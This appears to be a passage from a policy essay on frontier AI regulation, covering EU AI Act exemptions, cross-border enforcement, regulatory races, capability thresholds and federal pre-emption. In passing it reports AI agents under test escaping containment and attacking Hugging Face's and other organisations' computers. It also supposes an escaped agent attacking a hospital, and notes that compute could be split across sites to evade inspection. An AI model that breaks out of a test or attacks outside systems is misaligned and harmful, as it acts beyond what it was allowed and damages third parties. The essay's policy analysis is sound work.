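The legal dispute is about two exemptions. One covers models and systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. The other covers research, testing and development before a product goes on the market. Some lawyers think the second exempts both incidents from the Act. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

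The second exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, according to the text of the Act reproduced by DATUREX, a German data protection consultancy. One could argue that a test became a real-world test once the agents reached other organisations' computers. The companies could reply that they meant to run a closed test and that an accident doesn't change what kind of test it was.

Neither company could have avoided this dispute by testing its models in another country, because the exemption depends on what the company was doing rather than where its computers were. If the lawyers are right, the Act leaves a large gap in the oversight of testing even when no company moves its development abroad. If the Commission is right, the Act can apply to some of what an American developer does in its own laboratory, at least when the developer sells models in Europe.

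### Inspecting a laboratory from Brussels

On paper, the European Commission has strong powers over models on the EU market. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can demand a model's source code, its weights (the numbers set by training) and access to the computers that host it. It can ask for as much access as the company's own employees have, and can make the company switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. In an urgent case, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

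But these are orders to the company, and they don't allow EU officials to enter a data centre in Texas or Abu Dhabi. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it or restrict its sales, but both threats work best against a company that wants to stay in Europe. Remote access also limits evaluators to the model the company shows them, so they might not learn that it is running a stronger one in the same building.

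The Commission also needs people who can do this work. According to Lawfare, a report by the think tank Pour Demain recommended that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. That is more than the whole AI Office employs now.

A developer can withdraw from the EU altogether, as Google and Meta left China rather than comply with some of its rules. The Commission would then lose most of its influence over the company, but Europeans would still face some of the risk. For example, an AI agent that escapes from a laboratory abroad can attack a hospital in Lyon whether or not its developer has customers in France.

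### How governments respond when companies leave

Lancieri and colleagues describe regulation as a game with three steps:

1. A government regulates what companies do on its territory.
2. Each company complies, withdraws from the market, or evades the rule by moving the regulated work abroad while still supplying the same customers.
3. The government tolerates the evasion or extends its law to work done abroad.

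The CLOUD Act and competition law both followed this sequence. American and European authorities extended competition law to price-fixing agreements made in other countries when those agreements raised prices at home.

Companies can anticipate the third step. Suppose moving a laboratory costs $30 million and saves $20 million a year until the government extends its law. The move pays only if the government takes more than 18 months to respond. Lancieri and colleagues think this foresight is partly why evasion is fairly rare, even among companies that could easily supply their products from abroad.

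The EU's AI Act has from the start covered models offered in the EU wherever they were developed, so a developer avoids few of its requirements by moving its work abroad. Copyright is an exception. The Act requires developers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but it's unclear whether that law covers training in other countries. Lancieri and colleagues point out that this gives developers a reason to train outside the EU.

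### When standards fall and when they rise

Countries may lower their standards to attract companies, especially if other countries bear some of the harm. Suppose countries A and B both have strict safety rules. If only one relaxes its rules, it takes work worth 5 from the other. But each country that relaxes its rules does harm worth 4 to each country, because accidents cross borders. The table shows the results.

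| | B stays strict | B relaxes |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays strict** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −9, B: +1 |
| **A relaxes** | A: +1, B: −9 | A: −8, B: −8 |

Each country does better by relaxing its rules, whatever the other does, so both relax and both end up worse off. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* makes a similar argument about the race between the United States and China. It adds that governments overestimate the benefit of winning, because technical leads don't last. It reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months.

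The result depends on how much work a country gains by relaxing its rules. If it gained only 3, being the only one to relax would leave it with 3 − 4 = −1, and both countries would do better to stay strict. So far there is little evidence that lighter safety rules attract much frontier development, which suggests that governments have less reason to compete by relaxing them than companies claim.

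But governments may weaken oversight because they mistakenly believe that development will move. If both countries wrongly expect lighter rules to attract work worth 5, both will relax their rules and each will lose 8, even though no laboratory has moved. Lancieri and colleagues say that technology companies used the fear of losing the AI race to press California's governor to veto SB 1047.

The race is more likely where a law depends on something companies can move cheaply. In the United States, which company law applies to a company depends mainly on where it is incorporated, and it can change that without moving its staff. Inference Magazine reports that Tesla and SpaceX have moved their incorporation from Delaware to Texas, and that Delaware gets about a third of its revenue from business franchise taxes. Delaware therefore has a strong reason to keep companies happy.

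Standards tend to rise when a large market applies its rules to everyone who sells there and companies don't want to make separate versions. Companies may then ask other governments to adopt similar rules to avoid conflicting ones. OpenAI did something like this when it asked California to accept a commitment to the EU's code of practice. Governments that already want similar things agree more easily, so Lancieri and colleagues expect rules to align within groups of friendly countries rather than worldwide.

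### When uncertainty has other effects

Uncertainty could make the public safer if it delayed a dangerous project. A developer that postponed a large training run for a year would give researchers more time to work out how to test and control the model. That benefit would be smaller if a competitor trained a similar model in the meantime. The developer might also postpone its spending on safety, just as coal plants in Florida and Texas put off buying scrubbers.

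A move can also bring a developer under stricter law. No binding British law covers a laboratory's internal use of frontier models, but California's law probably would if a British laboratory moved its researchers to San Francisco to be near investors. Similarly, banks that set up in the euro area after Brexit came under another demanding supervisor.

More often, unsettled rules may weaken oversight even when no developer moves abroad. A developer that thinks the AI Act's research exemption covers its tests has less reason to spend money on containing them. Regulators may also hesitate to bring a case they could lose. OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July, and by early December the Commission hadn't opened formal proceedings. A cautious developer might instead follow the strictest reading of the law, but it would then bear costs that a less cautious competitor avoided.

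### Would scattered compute make an agreement harder to check?

If governments one day agree to limit very large training runs, they would need to check for cheating. Training on that scale is hard to hide in one place. If a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a run of 10^26 operations would take one chip about 2.9 million days, or 32,000 chips about 90 days. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the site would draw about 45 megawatts, enough to show up in electricity records.

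If the developer split the run equally among ten sites, each would draw only 4.5 megawatts and look much more like an ordinary data centre. The sites would have to exchange data over long distances, which would slow training, but a developer trying to avoid a limit might accept the delay.

Spreading the sites across more countries would make inspection politically harder, because inspectors would need permission from each government. If each government had an independent 95 per cent chance of cooperating, the chance that all would cooperate would be 86 per cent with three countries but only 36 per cent with twenty. Governments influence one another, so these figures only illustrate how quickly the problem could grow.

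Inspection would be easier because five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, and a few firms design nearly all the advanced chips. Inspectors could start with those companies' records of where their chips are, then check the records by visiting a sample of sites. A government that wanted to cheat would have to get chips that aren't in those records, by smuggling them or making its own.

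Inspectors with a complete list of chips would still need records of how the chips had been used, because a data centre can run models for customers one month and train a new one the next. Internal-only models would make cheating harder to notice, because there would be no public release to reveal them. Under an agreement that relied on companies to announce their models, these would go undetected even if every chip were in the same country.

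## Can safety rules be made predictable without being made weak?

A government can often make a safety rule clearer without requiring less of developers, mainly by explaining what counts as compliance and how the rule might change. But if it promises not to change the rule for many years, it risks being stuck with a rule that turns out to be wrong.

### Explaining what counts as compliance

Published technical guidance reduces uncertainty about what a rule requires, and it has some of the better evidence behind it. Stern found that later medical devices won approval much faster once the FDA had published guidance. For frontier AI, guidance could explain how to test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, and which results a developer must report. Such guidance does little to weaken safety, although a developer that knows the exact test questions could train its model to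 pass, so a regulator can publish the method and keep the questions secret.

Guidance can even make a rule stricter. Bullock notes that xAI complies with California's law by publishing a framework that describes its precautions only in general terms. The House draft of June 2026 would have let the Commerce Department set the "form, manner, and minimum quality" of such documents, so developers would have had a clearer idea of what to write and would have had to write more.

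A safe harbour reduces uncertainty about enforcement because the government promises to treat a company that follows a recognised standard as complying with the law. If that standard is poor or goes out of date, however, companies have little reason to do more than it requires. That is a serious problem for frontier AI. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, governments set the goal of defining when a model's risks become severe, but nobody has published a universally accepted set of thresholds, according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026). A cautious government could promise not to fine companies that follow the standard, while keeping its power to order changes.

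In a regulatory sandbox, a company tests a product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision and learns how the rules apply to it. Britain's financial regulator opened the first in 2016, and more than 70 jurisdictions had sandboxes by the early 2020s, according to *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025). *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a study in which British participants raised 15 per cent more funding and were 50 per cent more likely to raise capital. But regulators choose who takes part, and investors may treat selection as a sign of quality, so clearer rules may not explain these gains.

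Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, finds little research on whether sandboxes work. Sandboxes also take a lot of staff time and directly help only the few companies admitted. The EU's AI sandboxes, which are mainly for high-risk systems, can't relax the rules. Completing a trial doesn't give a company a legal presumption that it complies, but following the EU's harmonised standards does, so companies may prefer that route. Ahern also warns that sandboxes, though meant to reduce uncertainty, could encourage regulatory arbitrage if national sandboxes interpret the Act differently and companies shop around for the most convenient one.

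Sandboxes suit payment apps better than frontier models. A payments company can limit a trial to a few hundred customers, which limits the harm. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so even a small trial of a frontier model can do a lot of damage.

### Dates, old projects and foreign rules

With an advance timetable, developers know when a rule will start to apply. But the public goes without the rule's protection until then, and the timetable helps only if the government keeps to it. When the EU extended its deadlines for medical devices, it rewarded the manufacturers that had waited to comply.

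Governments can also let existing projects keep the old rules, which reduces uncertainty about how long a rule will last. The research on feed-in tariffs suggests that this protection makes companies invest sooner. How much it reduces safety depends on what the government exempts. Exempting a half-built data centre from a new construction standard may do little harm, but exempting every model trained before a law takes effect could leave some of the most dangerous models outside the law. A government could exempt older models from costly redesign for a year but still require their developers to report incidents.

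Under mutual recognition, one country accepts another's safety checks in place of its own, so a developer has fewer sets of rules to follow. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares nine American, European and voluntary frameworks for frontier AI. All nine call for developers to have a safety framework, publish it in some form, assess risks and take measures to reduce them. A developer could probably use much of the same paperwork in California and the EU.

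The frameworks cover different risks. The current American state bills define a catastrophe as more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, while the EU also covers large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. If the EU accepted a Californian risk assessment unchanged, perhaps nobody would check for manipulation or rights violations. Recognizing other countries' approvals can also weaken oversight if developers all seek approval from the most lenient country. A government can withdraw recognition too, a risk London's banks knew about when they considered relying on "equivalence", the EU's recognition of foreign financial rules.

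A narrow provision in California's SB 53 lets state officials accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's own. The federal rule must be about as strict or stricter, so the substitution doesn't make the reporting requirement lenient.

### A duty triggered by what a model can do

Suppose that once a model can give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon, the law requires its developer to keep it in a high-security facility and not release it until the facility is ready. The facility costs $50 million and takes a year to build. A developer expects to finish its next model in a year, and releasing it a year late would cost $400 million.

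If the developer builds the facility now, it spends $50 million whatever happens. If it waits and the model turns out to have the dangerous capability, it spends the $50 million anyway and loses another $400 million. It should therefore build now if it thinks the chance of the model having that capability is above 50 / 450, or about 11 per cent. Because the government announced the duty in advance, the developer can plan for it and has a reason to spend on safety before the law requires it.

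The developer still doesn't know when the duty will begin to apply. People often discover what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released it, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out. This is one reason laws usually rely on training compute, which a developer can estimate beforehand.

Compute is a poor guide to danger, though. In September 2024, the month California's governor vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the bill almost certainly wouldn't have covered it. Such models do better when they use more compute on each answer, but *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that existing thresholds count only training compute. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a useful threshold as a compromise between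 what regulators care about and what they can measure.

The law must also specify who decides whether a model has crossed the line. Many developers already have voluntary policies of this kind, under which they usually decide for themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an earlier Anthropic policy that left the "ultimate determination" to the chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer. The evidence for these decisions can be thin. By February 2026, Anthropic's models were scoring too well on most of its tests of autonomous work for the tests to be informative. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to conclude that its model couldn't easily replace junior researchers, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

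Developers can also change the thresholds in their safety rules. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects a company to rewrite a threshold if its model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. That may be sensible in a particular case, but a competitor or an insurer can't plan around a threshold that the developer can change. If a government official makes that decision instead, the developer has to worry that politics will influence it.

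A law could give the decision to a licensed outside evaluator, set a deadline of perhaps 30 days, and state what happens if the tests are inconclusive. The last provision matters because in 2025 several developers triggered early warnings or couldn't rule out that their new models had crossed a threshold, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Treating an inconclusive result as a crossing would make the rule stricter and easier to predict, since any developer near the threshold would know it had to prepare. However, some harmless models would get expensive protection.

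Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather have a law cover companies according to how much they spend on AI research or compute, which a company knows well in advance. Such a law could miss a small company with a dangerous model. A law could also combine the approaches, using spending to decide who must run tests and the test results to decide who needs the secure facility.

### Rules that stay fixed and rules that can change

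SB 1047 shows how a reassuring rule can go out of date. An early version made the definition of a covered model easier to update. According to Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* (2026), legislators later added a fixed threshold of $100 million in training costs, probably to assure start-ups that the bill wouldn't affect them. Within months of the bill's veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. If the bill had become law, California would have needed another act to change the threshold.

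A fixed rule can be costly. Suppose a government could promise not to change a light rule for ten years. There is a one in four chance that research will show after three years that the rule exposes the public to $40 million of harm a year. A stricter rule would prevent that harm but cost developers $10 million a year. Over the remaining seven years, the promise costs the public 0.25 × 7 × 40 = $70 million on average and saves developers 0.25 × 7 × 10 = $17.5 million. The government should make the promise only if the certainty is worth more than the difference, $52.5 million.

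Developers might not believe the promise anyway. A legislature can usually repeal what an earlier one passed, and after a serious accident it probably would.

Winter and Bullock argue that the government should avoid heavy regulation for now but spend generously on the staff, information and legal powers it would need to act quickly. One of their examples is a reporting rule proposed under President Biden, which would have required about five companies to email the government every few months. They think early, detailed rules tend to become outdated and are then hard to remove. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, for example, tried to govern home taping just before personal computers made the law mostly obsolete.

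Each option the government keeps open makes the rules less certain for developers, however. An agency that can redefine "frontier model" every year can start regulating a company that had planned to be exempt. Winter and Bullock accept that such an agency is also less accountable to voters than a legislature. Their best reply is that an unprepared government will still intervene in an emergency, but more clumsily. The sudden export order against Anthropic's Fable 5 model, two months after their essay, supports this reply.

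The case for early commitment is that it encourages investments that take years to pay off, like the wind farms that Texas attracted with a stable law. Commitment can also protect the public. Some coal plants put off installing scrubbers in the hope that the requirement would be repealed, but a developer that is sure a security requirement will survive the next election has no such reason to delay.

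A government may be able to get some of both benefits by committing to a procedure instead of a fixed rule. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a regulator and a company that don't know whether a technology is dangerous. They can learn by expanding its use, which they can't undo, or by waiting, which delays the technology's benefits. The company is too eager to expand because it doesn't bear all the harm. The regulator caps how far the company may expand by each date and changes the cap only in response to new information.

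Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that such a cap guarantees the best worst-case result for the public, whatever else the company learns privately and however much it gains from the technology. The company may go more slowly than the cap allows, but only to avoid a risk it might regret, and this caution also helps the public. They also prove that the cap is the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would never later want to replace. Developers therefore have more reason to believe in it than in a ten-year promise.

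The model has one company and a regulator who wants what is best for society, so it leaves out lobbying, elections and rival countries. A developer can use it to learn what will move the cap, but not where the cap will be in three years. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) similarly concludes that a sandbox's limits should move only when the regulator's beliefs about the technology change.

A law could set a review every two years, list the evidence that would justify a change, and require a year's notice of any stricter duty. A three-month training run would then rarely face a new rule halfway through. A data centre that lasts 15 years would go through seven reviews, but this matters less because safety rules have little effect on where companies build data centres. The government would still need an exception for emergencies, and developers could never fully predict its use. A short time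 limit on emergency orders, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, limits how much a developer can lose.

### Ending the uncertainty by overriding the states

Pre-emption can settle which government makes the rules, but it may also weaken them. The ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the US Senate rejected in 2025, would have put almost nothing in their place. The June 2026 House draft was much more demanding, but it also would have weakened some rules. California requires large AI companies to watermark the images, audio and video their systems generate. The draft would have replaced this requirement with voluntary standards, according to a summary by the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026).

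Ending uncertainty early can harm the public even when a government doesn't lower its standards, as the simulation of the mercury rule for coal plants showed. But pre-emption doesn't have to weaken the rules. The Senate draft that Stan described paired it with a federal power to block unsafe models.

A temporary ban on state laws can also postpone the uncertainty. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the June draft would have barred state laws for three years, and that the federal centre overseeing the new audits would also have lost its powers three years after the law passed. Developers would have had fairly clear rules for three years and very little idea of what came next. Bullock has the opposite worry, that Congress would find it so hard to pass anything else that the 2026 rules would stay in place long after they had become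 inadequate.

In November 2026, Lori Trahan, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, published a summary in which the Act's pre-emption clause had become a federal floor, which would let stricter state laws survive. The full text still wasn't public at the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A floor protects the public better than a ceiling, because states can add to it when new risks appear. But it is less predictable for developers, who would know the federal minimum but not how much more states might require.

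### Is a company asking for clarity or leniency?

The best test is whether the company would accept a clear rule about as strict as the one it already expects. The bill in the earlier example has an even chance of costing a developer $20 million a year or nothing, which averages $10 million. If the developer would prefer a rule certain to cost $12 million, uncertainty is a burden it would pay at least $2 million a year to avoid. If it would accept no certain cost above $10 million, it wants a lighter rule. Refusing a certain cost of $20 million would prove nothing, because even a company that hates uncertainty would rather keep its chance of paying nothing.

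The June draft came close to such an offer by combining one national rule with outside audits twice a year. The industry group NetChoice supported the effort in general but objected to the "aggressive auditing regime", Roll Call reported. It wanted the single rule but not all of the strictness. NetChoice said the audits could expose trade secrets, a reasonable concern that Congress could address by restricting what auditors may keep or share. If the group still objected after that, it would more likely be seeking leniency than protecting trade secrets.

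Another industry group, CCIA, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions. Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't show how much clarity is worth, because overriding state laws removes their requirements as well as the differences between them. Broadband Breakfast asks whether CCIA would accept a federal floor. A refusal wouldn't show whether CCIA objects to strict rules or inconsistent ones, since states could still add different rules above the floor. A better test would be whether CCIA would accept a single national law as strict as Illinois's.

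A company that accepts a strict rule may have motives other than wanting clarity. It may already comply, or expect the rule to hurt smaller competitors, as one executive suggested when OpenAI asked California for tougher duties. Accepting a hypothetical rule also doesn't commit a company to anything. The amendments a company proposes are better evidence, because a company that wants clarity can point to the vague words and suggest precise ones that are just as strict.

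The same test can be applied to supporters of strict rules. Bullock thinks most of the AI safety groups that opposed the June draft would have supported it, or at least dropped their opposition, if it had clearly overridden only the three state laws that its own safety rules would replace.
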